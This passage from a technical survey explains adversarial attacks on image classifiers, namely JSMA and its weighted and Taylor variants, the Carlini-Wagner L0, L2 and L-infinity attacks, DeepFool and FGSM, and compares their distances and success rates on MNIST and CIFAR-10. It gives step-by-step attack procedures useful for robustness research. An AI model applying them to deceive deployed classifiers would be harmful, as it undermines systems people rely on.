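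The one run that did trigger resets is better evidence. It finished at 50.61%. When Pan repeated it with a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. The method doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights. It can also miss a collapse. In one failed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

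## JSMA: changing a few pixels chosen by a saliency map

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues changes only a few pixels, each as far as the valid pixel range allows, whereas L-BFGS and FGSM spread their changes over much of the image. Because the L0 distance has no useful gradient, JSMA scores the pixels by how much they would help the target class, turns the best two white, and repeats until the network outputs the target label. It is a targeted white-box attack that doesn't require the training data.

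### The Jacobian

JSMA uses the Jacobian instead of the gradient of the loss. The Jacobian is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Its entry ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the logit of class j changes as pixel value i increases. The table has 7,840 entries for an MNIST image and 30,720 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's ten rows, so it shows whether a pixel raises the loss but not which classes are responsible. With the separate rows, an attacker can tell a pixel that raises the target's logit from one that only lowers another class's logit.

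Papernot and colleagues compute the table by differentiating layer by layer from input to output, and call the result the forward derivative. They describe this approach as much more powerful than earlier gradient methods. But by the chain rule, working backwards from each logit gives the same numbers, so any advantage comes from keeping the rows separate.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" illustrates the idea with a tiny network trained on the logical AND of two inputs, which should output 1 only if both inputs round to 1. At (1, 0.37) its output is 0.11. At (1, 0.43) the output is 0.95, although 0.43 still rounds to 0. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input peaks sharply in this region and is small when either input is near 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change in that input will change the output a lot.

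### Scoring one pixel

To get the target label t, the attacker wants the target's logit to rise and the other logits to fall. For each pixel i, let

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here α is the effect of brightening the pixel on the target class, and β is the total effect on all the other classes. The saliency map gives each pixel a score:

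$$S_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha_i\beta_i & \text{if } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta_i < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pixel therefore qualifies only if brightening it raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the others. Multiplying the two effects favours pixels that do both substantially. A pixel with α = 10 and β = −0.1 scores 1, while one with α = 2 and β = −2 scores 4. To darken pixels instead, the attacker looks for a negative α and a positive β.

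Saliency maps were already used to visualise which parts of an image affect a network's output. Papernot and colleagues adapted them to choose which pixels to change.

### Scoring pairs of pixels

Papernot and colleagues say that very few pixels meet both conditions, so they score pairs of pixels instead. They add the two pixels' α values, separately add their β values, apply the sign conditions to the two sums, and use the sums to compute the score −αβ. One pixel can then compensate for a condition that the other fails. In their example, one pixel has (α, β) = (5, 0.1) and another has (−0.5, −6). Neither qualifies alone, but their sums are (4.5, −5.9), which gives the pair a score of about 26.6.

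Pairing can also change which pixels look best. Suppose pixels A, B and C have (α, β) values of (2, 1), (1, −3) and (3, −0.5).

| Pixels | α | β | Score −αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | doesn't qualify |
| B | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.5 | doesn't qualify |
| B and C | 4 | −3.5 | **14** |

Pixel A doesn't qualify alone because brightening it also raises the other classes' outputs. Pixel B lowers those outputs by more than A raises them, so A and B qualify together. Pixel C can't offset A's effect, so A and C don't qualify. The attack picks B and C, which have a joint score of 14. This is about three times the sum of their separate scores because the joint score multiplies C's large α by B's large negative β.

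Groups of three or more pixels would offer more ways to compensate, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with their size.

### The algorithm and its settings

1. Start with x′ = x and a search set that contains every pixel.
2. Compute the Jacobian at x′.
3. Find α and β for every pair in the search set. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the highest −αβ.
4. Add θ to both pixels and keep them within the box.
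5. Remove each of the two pixels from the search set if it is now fully black or white.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the network outputs the target label, the search set is empty, or the attack has reached its maximum number of steps.

For their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, because smaller or negative steps led to more altered pixels. With this setting, each chosen pixel turns white in one step and leaves the search set. They limited the attack to 14.5% of the pixels because they found that a higher limit hardly raised the success rate. On MNIST, this limit allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels in total.

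Carlini and Wagner note that JSMA's results need no rounding to make a valid image file, because JSMA sets pixels only to black or white. But its perturbations are large under the L2 and L-infinity distances. For example, turning 32 black pixels white gives an L2 distance of 5.7 and an L-infinity distance of 1.

### Logits or softmax outputs

Papernot and colleagues wrote their formulas with the softmax outputs F but used the logits Z in their MNIST experiments. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F.

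The condition on β does nothing in the softmax version. The ten softmax outputs always sum to 1, so when a pixel changes, the changes in the outputs cancel:

$$\sum_j F(x)_j = 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \sum_j \frac{\partial F(x)_j}{\partial x_i} = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \beta_i = -\alpha_i$$

Whenever α is positive, β is negative and the score −αβ equals α². JSMA-F therefore picks the pair with the largest positive α. A pair's α is the sum of one number from each pixel, so this pair always consists of the two pixels with the largest individual α. An attacker can find them by ranking the pixels, without comparing pairs.

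These are also the two pixels that lower the target's cross-entropy loss fastest when brightened. The derivative of log F(x)ₜ is the derivative of F(x)ₜ divided by F(x)ₜ, and F(x)ₜ is the same for every pixel. JSMA-F and a targeted FGSM attack therefore start from the same gradient, but FGSM uses the sign of every entry, while JSMA-F uses only the two entries that favour the target most.

Papernot and colleagues preferred the logits because softmax can produce extreme derivatives, which they say make the saliency map less accurate. If the target class's softmax output is one in a million, for instance, all its derivatives are tiny. But they shrink by the same factor for every pixel, so the ranking of pixels stays the same unless the computer rounds the derivatives to zero, as happens on defensively distilled networks.

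JSMA-Z has a different weakness. It counts all nine other classes equally, however unlikely they are, and ignores that only differences between logits matter. Suppose brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 5 and each of the others by 1. The target would gain 4 on every other class, but JSMA-Z would reject the pixel because β would be 9. Carlini and Wagner call it perhaps surprising that this version works on ordinary networks at all.

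In their tests, which set no limit on the number of changes, JSMA-F needed fewer changes on MNIST and JSMA-Z needed fewer on CIFAR-10. With a randomly chosen target, JSMA-F changed an average of 45 pixels on MNIST and JSMA-Z changed 56. On CIFAR-10, JSMA-F needed an average of 110 changes and JSMA-Z needed 58. Both reached the target label every time.

### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet that had a test accuracy of 99.41%. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a hidden layer of 500 units.

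The first experiment used one image of each digit and set no limit on the number of pixels JSMA could change. JSMA succeeded for all 90 combinations of digit and target, changing 2 to 108 pixels (0.26% to 13.78% of the image).

The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, and each image was attacked once for every wrong label. Of these 270,000 attacks, 97.10% succeeded within the limit of 112 pixels. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. The success rates for the three sets were within 0.2 percentage points, so training images were no harder to attack than the others.

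Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attacks. The successful attacks changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes the information a network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler reason may be that most pixels in an MNIST image are already black, so few can be darkened.

Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. Among the targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The class probabilities during the attacks showed that the hard combinations needed more changes to leave the original class, but the number of further changes needed to reach the target was about the same for all combinations. This pattern is partly to be expected because the attack could only add white. A 1 has few white pixels, and adding more to an 8 does not make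 it look more like a 1.

They also tried to predict the difficulty from the first step. Their measure, the adversarial distance, is 1 minus the share of pixel pairs with a non-zero score. Its average over 1,000 images was high for roughly the same combinations of digits that had been hard to attack, which means that few pixel pairs meet the sign conditions at the start in the hard cases.

In another test, Papernot et al. started from a black image and ran the attack once with each digit as the target. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable, which they took as a sign that the saliency map finds pixels relevant to each class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with stronger attacks, none of the digits were recognisable. The network classifies much sparser patterns than JSMA's as the target digits, so the recognisable shapes are weak evidence of what it requires.

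### Whether people could still read the digits

An adversarial example is useful as evidence only if the correct label hasn't changed, so Papernot and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The paper reports 349 participants, but its three groups add up to 461, so some people may have taken part more than once.

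| Images | Recognised as a digit | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels altered | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% altered | not given | 71% |

The 14.29% threshold is 112 pixels, the most that the attack could change in the main experiment. The 90% figure covers all images with changes up to that threshold, so people may have done better on images with the average change of 32 pixels.

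One group saw images made with different values of θ. For values between −0.7 and 0.7, people identified the digits about as well as they did the originals. At −1 and +1, they identified 90.5% and 90% correctly. An attacker could therefore choose a θ closer to zero to make the digits easier to read, but would have to alter more pixels to change the label.

The questions tested only whether people could name the digit, and people could have done that even if they noticed every white speck. The answers therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbations. Carlini and Wagner describe the changes made by their own L0 attack as visually noticeable, even though it alters fewer pixels than JSMA. The share of images that people failed to identify correctly also rose from 4.7% to 10%, so the label wasn't always as clear after the attack.

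A program can easily detect the specks too. Papernot and colleagues added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and always got a higher total for the adversarial examples than for the unaltered images. They caution that this may not work in other settings.

### The cost of searching pairs

An image with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to score at each step. That is 306,936 pairs on MNIST and 4,717,056 on CIFAR-10, where JSMA treats each colour value as a separate input. Scoring a pair takes only two additions and a multiplication, but the scores change after every step, so a full run of 56 steps requires up to 17 million scores on MNIST and 264 million on CIFAR-10.

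Papernot and colleagues could make each adversarial MNIST example in less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor. Building the saliency map took the longest.

The pair search becomes impractical for larger images. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299×299 colour images, which have 268,203 inputs and about 36 billion pairs. They estimate 2³⁶ operations per step, or about 69 billion, counting each pair in both orders. When they dropped the pair search, the success rate fell sharply, so they recorded both JSMA-Z and JSMA-F as failing on every ImageNet image. These failures result from the amount of computation the search requires and aren't evidence that the network is robust under L0. JSMA-F doesn't need the search, because ranking the individual pixels gives the same pair.

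Researchers are still trying to make the attack faster. For example, *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes decoupling the gradients.

### Why JSMA misses smaller sets of pixels

Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a best-first search without backtracking. The attack never restores a pixel it has turned white, even if later changes make that change unnecessary. JSMA can also choose the wrong pixels, because it compares slopes at the current image but then changes the pixels as far as possible. A steep slope may flatten out long before a pixel reaches white.

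A small example has both problems. Take four black pixels, a, b, c and d, and a network with two classes whose logits are m for the target and −m for the original class:

$$m = -1 + 2\min(a, 0.2) + 2\min(b, 0.2) + 0.6c + 0.6d$$

The label changes when m rises above zero. Brightening a or b has a strong effect at first but none once the pixel reaches 0.2, while brightening c or d has a weaker effect that continues until the pixel is white.

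| White pixels | m | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | original |
| a and b (JSMA's first step) | −0.2 | original |
| a, b, c and d (JSMA's second step) | 1 | target |
| c and d only | 0.2 | target |

At the start, the pair a and b has α = 4 and β = −4, for a score of 16. The pair c and d scores 1.44. JSMA therefore turns a and b white, finds that the label hasn't changed, and turns c and d white as well. It returns an adversarial example with an L0 distance of 4, although changing c and d alone would have been enough. JSMA would have found this smaller set if it had checked at the end whether any pixel could return to its original value.

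An L0 distance from JSMA is therefore often a loose upper bound on the minimum distance. Later attacks search for pixels differently. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and freezes the least useful ones. Sparse-PGD chooses a new set of pixels when progress stalls. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) rates Sparse-PGD as the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget.

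### Maximal JSMA

The original attack needs a target label and a fixed direction, either brightening or darkening. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, removed these requirements with two variants. The non-targeted variant chooses pixels that lower the model's output for the current class and raise its outputs for the others. Maximal JSMA also lets the direction vary. At each step, it scores brightening and darkening for every pair of pixels, both towards each wrong label and away from the current one, and makes the highest-scoring change. With ten classes, this takes 20 saliency maps per step instead of one.

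*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) compares non-targeted JSMA with Maximal JSMA on 1,000 photographs of traffic signs, which are the same size as CIFAR-10 images. The non-targeted version succeeded on 91.35% of them and altered 20.7 inputs per image on average. Maximal JSMA succeeded on 98.44% and altered an average of 19.0, but took about twice as long.

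### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

Combey and colleagues also tried to correct how JSMA-Z treats unlikely classes. In their example, an image has softmax outputs of 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2, 0.01 for class 3 and 0 for the rest, and the target is class 2. The attacker only needs to raise class 2 above class 1, but JSMA-Z gives as much weight to lowering the logits of classes whose probability is already zero as to lowering the logit of class 1.

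This can lead JSMA-Z to choose a pixel that hurts the attack. Suppose there are ten classes, and brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 1 and class 1's by 2, lowers the logits of the seven classes with zero probability by 1 each, and doesn't change class 3's. Then α = 1 and β = 2 − 7 = −5, so the pixel qualifies with a score of 5, although the target falls further behind class 1.

Weighted JSMA multiplies each class's derivative by that class's softmax output:

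$$\beta_i = \sum_{j\neq t} F(x)_j\,\frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, β becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the attack rejects the pixel. The weights come from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log F(x)_t}{\partial x_i} = \big(1-F(x)_t\big)\frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j\neq t} F(x)_j\,\frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

JSMA-F ranks pixels by this whole expression. Weighted JSMA requires the target's logit to rise and the weighted sum to fall, and then multiplies the two effects. Any single pixel that meets both conditions therefore raises the target's probability, which JSMA-Z does not guarantee. But weighted JSMA still rejects some useful pixels, including the earlier one that raised the target's logit by 5 and every other logit by 1.

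Taylor JSMA also accounts for how far each pixel can move. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so it usually has less effect than a black pixel with the same slope. The attack multiplies each pixel's α and β by 1 − xᵢ, the distance to white. The best L0 perturbation of a linear score uses the same factor.

The table gives the results of targeted attacks on all correctly classified test images. On both datasets, the attacks could take up to 56 steps and change up to 112 inputs, about 14.5% of the inputs on MNIST and 3.7% on CIFAR-10.

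| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST inputs altered | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 inputs altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

The averages include only successful attacks. The two variants also succeeded on many images where JSMA failed. Those images were probably harder, so the averages may understate the variants' advantage. The weighting accounts for most of the improvement on both datasets.

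JSMA's success rate on MNIST was 10 percentage points lower in Combey and colleagues' experiment than in the original by Papernot and colleagues. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their better-trained LeNet, which had an accuracy of 99.98% on the training images and 99.49% on the test images. They also trained a weaker LeNet, with accuracies of 99.34% and 98.94%, and JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attacks on it using the first 1,000 test images. Papernot and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.93% on the training images and 99.41% on the test images. Networks rarely do better on test images than on training images, so Papernot and colleagues may have swapped the two figures. If so, their network was about as accurate as the weaker LeNet.

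The 97% success rate therefore depends partly on the network attacked. Taylor JSMA reached the target on nearly 99% of attempts with the same pixel limit, so JSMA's lower success rate does not mean that the better-trained network is much more robust.

The variants are also somewhat faster because they need fewer steps. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with Weighted JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA. The variants took about 100 seconds to make all nine targeted examples for a single CIFAR-10 image. They still search all the pairs, so they don't scale to large images either.

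### Training on JSMA examples

Adding JSMA examples to the training set gives modest protection. Papernot and colleagues trained a new MNIST network with 18,000 of them. When they attacked this network, JSMA's success rate fell by 7.2% and the average share of altered pixels rose by 37.5%.

Combey and colleagues added 20,000 JSMA examples to the training set and tested the new network with all three attacks. The success rate of JSMA fell from 87% to 78%, and that of Taylor JSMA from 99% to 85%. Successful Taylor JSMA attacks altered 53 pixels on average, up from 36. The protection thus extended to an attack the network hadn't trained against, but most images could still be made adversarial by changing at most 112 pixels.

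## The three attacks compared on the same networks

The success rates given so far for L-BFGS, FGSM and JSMA come from different networks, images and definitions of success, so they don't show which attack gets closest to the minimum distance. Carlini and Wagner ran JSMA, FGSM and iterated FGSM on the same two networks, one for MNIST with 99.5% accuracy and one for CIFAR-10 with 80%. They added DeepFool and three new attacks of their own, one for each distance, but did not include L-BFGS in the comparison.

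The comparison used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, and every attack except DeepFool had a target label. An attack succeeded if the network output that label, however large the change. FGSM needs a budget ε in advance, so a search found the smallest ε that worked, and the attack counted as a failure if none did. The ε for iterated FGSM, which took steps of 1/256, was chosen in the same way. The results are therefore minimum distances, even for attacks that normally use a fixed budget.

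### An objective that stops at the boundary

The new attacks are known as CW attacks, here CW0, CW2 and CW∞ after the distance each one minimises. All three replace the cross-entropy loss of L-BFGS, which can lead the optimiser to confident but distant examples. After comparing several candidates, Carlini and Wagner chose an objective based on logits:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

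The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes, so f is positive while that logit exceeds the target's and reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others before f stops falling. They set κ to 0, so once the target has the highest logit, any further change adds distance without lowering f.

CW2 minimises ‖δ‖2² + c·f(x + δ). The constant c multiplies the objective f instead of the distance, so a larger c favours changing the label. In the four-pixel example, with weights (4, −2, 1, −1) and a score of 1, f equals the score while the score is positive. If c is below 1/11, the best perturbation is −(c/2)w, which leaves the score at 1 − 11c, short of the boundary. For every c above 1/11, the best perturbation is −w/22, the shortest that reaches the boundary, with length 0.213. With cross-entropy, only c = 5.5 gave that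 result.

A network's logits are not linear, so c still matters. If c is too large, the distance has little influence on the optimiser's first steps, and the optimiser can end at a solution far from the original image, so the attack searches for a suitable c. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) lists the published code's defaults as nine search steps starting from c = 0.001, with 1,000 iterations per step. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 iterations per search step in their own experiments.

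Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel value p between 0 and 1 by writing it as p = ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searching over v. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every v gives a valid pixel, so they can use Adam, a standard optimiser that doesn't handle limits. But p barely changes with v near black or white. Its slope is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at mid-grey, about 0.02 at p = 0.01 and zero at black. Most MNIST pixels start at or near 0 or 1, so a program has to move them slightly inside that range before the search can change them.

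### Discarding pixels for L0

CW0 starts with every pixel free to change. It runs CW2, then multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of f for that pixel to estimate how much the change lowered f. It restores the original value of the pixel whose change lowered f least and never changes that pixel again. Then it runs CW2 on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and repeats until CW2 can no longer reach the target.

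The rule as printed removes the pixel with the lowest product of slope and change. This would be the most useful pixel, because a change that lowers f has a negative product. The explanation in the text shows that the rule is meant to remove the pixel with the smallest effect. A simpler rule, removing the pixel with the smallest change, gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large.

JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty set and adding pixels. Carlini and Wagner argue that removal is better because a complete adversarial example can be used to identify which pixels aren't needed, while JSMA has to select pixels by estimating which ones will become useful. CW0 is also greedy. It never restores a pixel it has discarded, so the number of pixels it changes is only an upper bound on the minimum.

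### A shrinking threshold for L-infinity

An L-infinity attack that directly minimises c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ can stall because the distance term penalises only the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. At each step, f raises both changes by 0.01, and the distance term lowers the larger one by 0.02. The changes become 0.49 and 0.50, then 0.50 and 0.49 again.

CW∞ instead penalises every change above a threshold τ:

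$$\text{minimise}\quad c\cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

With τ = 0.45, the penalty reduces the changes to both pixels at once, to 0.49 and 0.48 after one step. (The paper prints δᵢ without the absolute value, which would leave darkening unpenalised.) The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. The attack stops when it can't bring every change below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.16 takes about 17 reductions.

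### DeepFool, the L2 baseline

DeepFool, which found shorter perturbations than L-BFGS, steps repeatedly to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the network. With two classes, these steps are Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the network's boundary.

Each step is the shortest from the current point, but the total need not be the shortest from the original image. Suppose two pixels change the logit gap as follows:

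$$m(\delta) = 0.2 - \delta_1 - 10\,\delta_2^2$$

At the original image, the slope for the second pixel is zero, so DeepFool changes only the first pixel and reaches the boundary at (0.2, 0), a distance of 0.2. The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.05, 0.12), at a distance of 0.13. CW2 would also fail to find this point if it started exactly at the original image, so Carlini and Wagner also start from several random points nearby. An earlier version of their paper reports that these extra starts shortened the perturbations by 12% on average.

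### Average-case results

In the average case, the target is a random wrong label. Each distance below is the mean over successful attacks. Every attack except FGSM succeeded every time, and FGSM's success rate is in brackets.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | JSMA-Z | 56 | 58 |
| L0 | JSMA-F | 45 | 110 |
| L0 | CW0 | **16** | **13** |
| L2 | CW2 | **1.76** | **0.33** |
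| L-infinity | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| L-infinity | Iterated FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| L-infinity | CW∞ | **0.16** | **0.013** |

CW0 needed about a third as many changes as the better JSMA version on MNIST, and fewer than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. The gap is wider for the hardest targets. In the worst case on MNIST, JSMA-Z changed 180 pixels on average and still failed on 2% of images, while CW0 changed 33 and never failed. Papernot and colleagues stopped JSMA at 112 pixels, so many of these JSMA-Z attacks would have counted as failures under that limit.

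DeepFool has no average-case result because it can't aim for a chosen label. The fairest comparison is with CW2's best case, in which CW2 attacks all nine wrong labels and keeps the closest result. On MNIST, the mean distance was 2.11 for DeepFool and 1.36 for CW2. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for CW2. According to the paper, its L0 and L2 attacks find examples with 2 to 10 times less distortion than earlier attacks, but for L2 on MNIST the factor is only 1.6.

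DeepFool's fivefold disadvantage on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect the implementation, since Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of the attack. *Feature Squeezing* ran the original DeepFool code on a more accurate CIFAR-10 network and got an average distance of 0.235, lower than the 0.288 for a targeted version of CW2. CW2 had the harder task because it was targeted, but a fivefold gap would still be surprising given that result.

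### Evidence on L-BFGS

The earlier version of the paper by Carlini and Wagner does include L-BFGS, but on different networks, so its figures can't go into the table above. On MNIST, L-BFGS reached every target at an average L2 distance of 3.24, compared with 1.51 for CW2. On a CIFAR-10 network with 85% accuracy, it succeeded on 83% of images at a distance of 3.13, compared with 0.31 for CW2. These results suggest that L-BFGS was a weak baseline, at least as implemented there.

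Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared L-BFGS with untargeted FGSM on two networks for each dataset. With ε set to the smallest value at which FGSM fooled the network on 90% of the images, FGSM's perturbations were 3 to 5 times as long as those of L-BFGS under L2. On the MNIST LeNet, the average FGSM perturbation was as long as the image itself. This comparison favours L-BFGS because FGSM limits the L-infinity distance rather than L2. FGSM was far faster, at 10 to 180 milliseconds per image.

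### Why FGSM fails on half the targets

Carlini and Wagner's 42% success rate for FGSM does not contradict the error rates of 89% to 99.9% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for most of their MNIST classifiers, because the papers defined success differently. Goodfellow and colleagues used an untargeted attack and counted any wrong label, while Carlini and Wagner required one particular label. The best and worst cases show how much this requirement affects the success rate.

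| Attack | Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 0.22 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterated FGSM | MNIST | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Iterated FGSM | CIFAR-10 | **0.0078** | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| CW∞ | MNIST | **0.13** | **0.16** | **0.23** |
| CW∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | **0.013** | **0.019** |

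One FGSM step could reach at least one wrong label for every MNIST image, but it couldn't reach all nine wrong labels for any image. On average, it could reach about four of the nine, a success rate of 42%.

Raising ε doesn't fix FGSM's failures. FGSM computes the gradient once, so for a given image and target every ε gives a point on the same path, which bends only where pixels reach black or white. At ε = 1, every pixel that moves has reached black or white, so the path ends. If the path never passes through the region that the network labels as the target, no ε works. Iterated FGSM changes direction as it goes, and it reached every target on both networks.

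Chen and colleagues repeated the targeted test on networks of the same design, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. FGSM succeeded on 42.5% of the MNIST images and 52.3% of the CIFAR-10 images, almost the same rates as in the original test. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested untargeted FGSM on five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences. With a search over ε, FGSM changed the label of about 98% of images.

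Untargeted attacks don't always succeed, though. In *Feature Squeezing*, untargeted FGSM fooled an MNIST network on only 46% of images with an ε of about 0.3. That test used one direction and one ε, while a best-case attack tries nine directions and any ε. The network also matters, since FGSM fooled the maxout network on 89% of images with a smaller ε of 0.25.

### Where iterated FGSM wins

In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones. The table contradicts this in one cell, the best case on CIFAR-10, where CW∞ had a mean distance of 0.0092, 18% larger than the 0.0078 of iterated FGSM. Some of the difference may arise because CW∞ lowers its threshold by 10% at a time, so it can stop up to 11% above the distance it could have reached with smaller reductions.

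The gap is small in absolute terms, about a third of one brightness step. Iterated FGSM was also only slightly worse in most of the other cells, and it succeeded every time. The higher success rate that Carlini and Wagner claim for CW∞ therefore holds only in comparison with single-step FGSM.

Later results favour iterated FGSM more strongly. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by comparing its distances with the smallest distance any attack found for each image, so an attack that always matched the smallest would score 100%. On the CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity, iterated FGSM scored 94.6%, single-step FGSM 62.9% and CW∞ 62.5%.

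The limit on passes puts CW∞ at a disadvantage. Most implementations of the CW attacks default to 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, and Cinà and colleagues reduced this to stay within the limit. Their ranking measures how well attacks perform with limited computation, whereas the 2016 comparison let CW∞ run for much longer. Newer attacks did better still, with top scores of 98.4% under L0, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L-infinity. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. DeepFool was among the five worst under L2, at 40.6%.

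### Why CIFAR-10 needs smaller changes

In the average case, the L-infinity distance for CW∞ was 12 times smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and the L2 distance for CW2 was 5 times smaller. Spread evenly over the image, the L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST is a change of about 16 brightness steps per pixel, and the 0.33 on CIFAR-10 is 1.5 steps per colour value. Only the L0 distances are similar, at 16 changes on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, but a CIFAR-10 image has almost four times as many values to choose from.

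This larger number of inputs could explain part of the difference. For a linear score with the same margin and typical weight size, 3.9 times as many inputs would make the L-infinity distance 3.9 times smaller and the L2 distance about 2 times smaller, but the measured factors are 12 and 5. Tanay and Griffin also found, using enlarged digits, that extra pixels don't necessarily make an image easier to attack.

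The CIFAR-10 network's ordinary mistakes do not explain the gap either. If the 20% of test images that it misclassifies were counted as zero distance in CW2's best-case mean of 0.17, the mean for the rest would be 0.21, still far below the 1.36 on MNIST. Chen and colleagues used only correctly classified images, and CW2 still required a distance of 1.97 on MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10.

Low accuracy is also an unlikely cause. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, and the more accurate one was fooled by smaller perturbations. The images are a more plausible cause. Handwritten digits differ in their bright strokes on a black background, so turning one into another takes large changes to some pixels. Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain many faint patterns that help a network predict the class. Small changes can reverse these patterns. None of these comparisons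 isolates the effect of the images, because the networks for the two datasets also differ.

### One perturbation, three scores

The results can't show whether networks are more vulnerable under L0, L2 or L-infinity. An L0 distance of 16 and an L-infinity distance of 0.16 have different units and no fixed conversion between them. Turning 16 black MNIST pixels white gives an L2 distance of 4, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.16 gives a similar distance of 4.5, so neither is clearly the smaller change.

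*Feature Squeezing* measured every attack under all three distances, using 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. The MNIST network was 99.43% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network was 94.84% accurate. FGSM, iterated FGSM and DeepFool were untargeted. The other attacks targeted the next class, so the network had to classify a 3 as a 4. L0 is given as the share of the image's pixels that were changed.

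| Attack | Dataset | Success | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 46% | 56% | 5.91 | 0.302 | 0.002 |
| Iterated FGSM | MNIST | 91% | 51% | 4.76 | 0.302 | 0.01 |
| CW∞ | MNIST | 100% | 49% | 4.09 | **0.251** | 51 |
| CW2 | MNIST | 99% | 44% | **2.87** | 0.656 | 0.3 |
| CW0 | MNIST | 100% | **4.7%** | 4.54 | 0.996 | 69 |
| JSMA | MNIST | 71% | **4.7%** | 4.33 | 1.000 | 0.8 |
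| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 85% | 99.7% | 0.86 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Iterated FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 99.3% | 0.37 | **0.008** | 0.2 |
| CW∞ | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 99.0% | 0.45 | 0.012 | 225 |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 99.5% | **0.24** | 0.028 | 0.4 |
| CW2 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 77% | 0.29 | 0.034 | 10 |
| CW0 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | **1.9%** | 2.10 | 0.650 | 367 |
| JSMA | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 7.9% | 4.95 | 0.896 | 8.4 |

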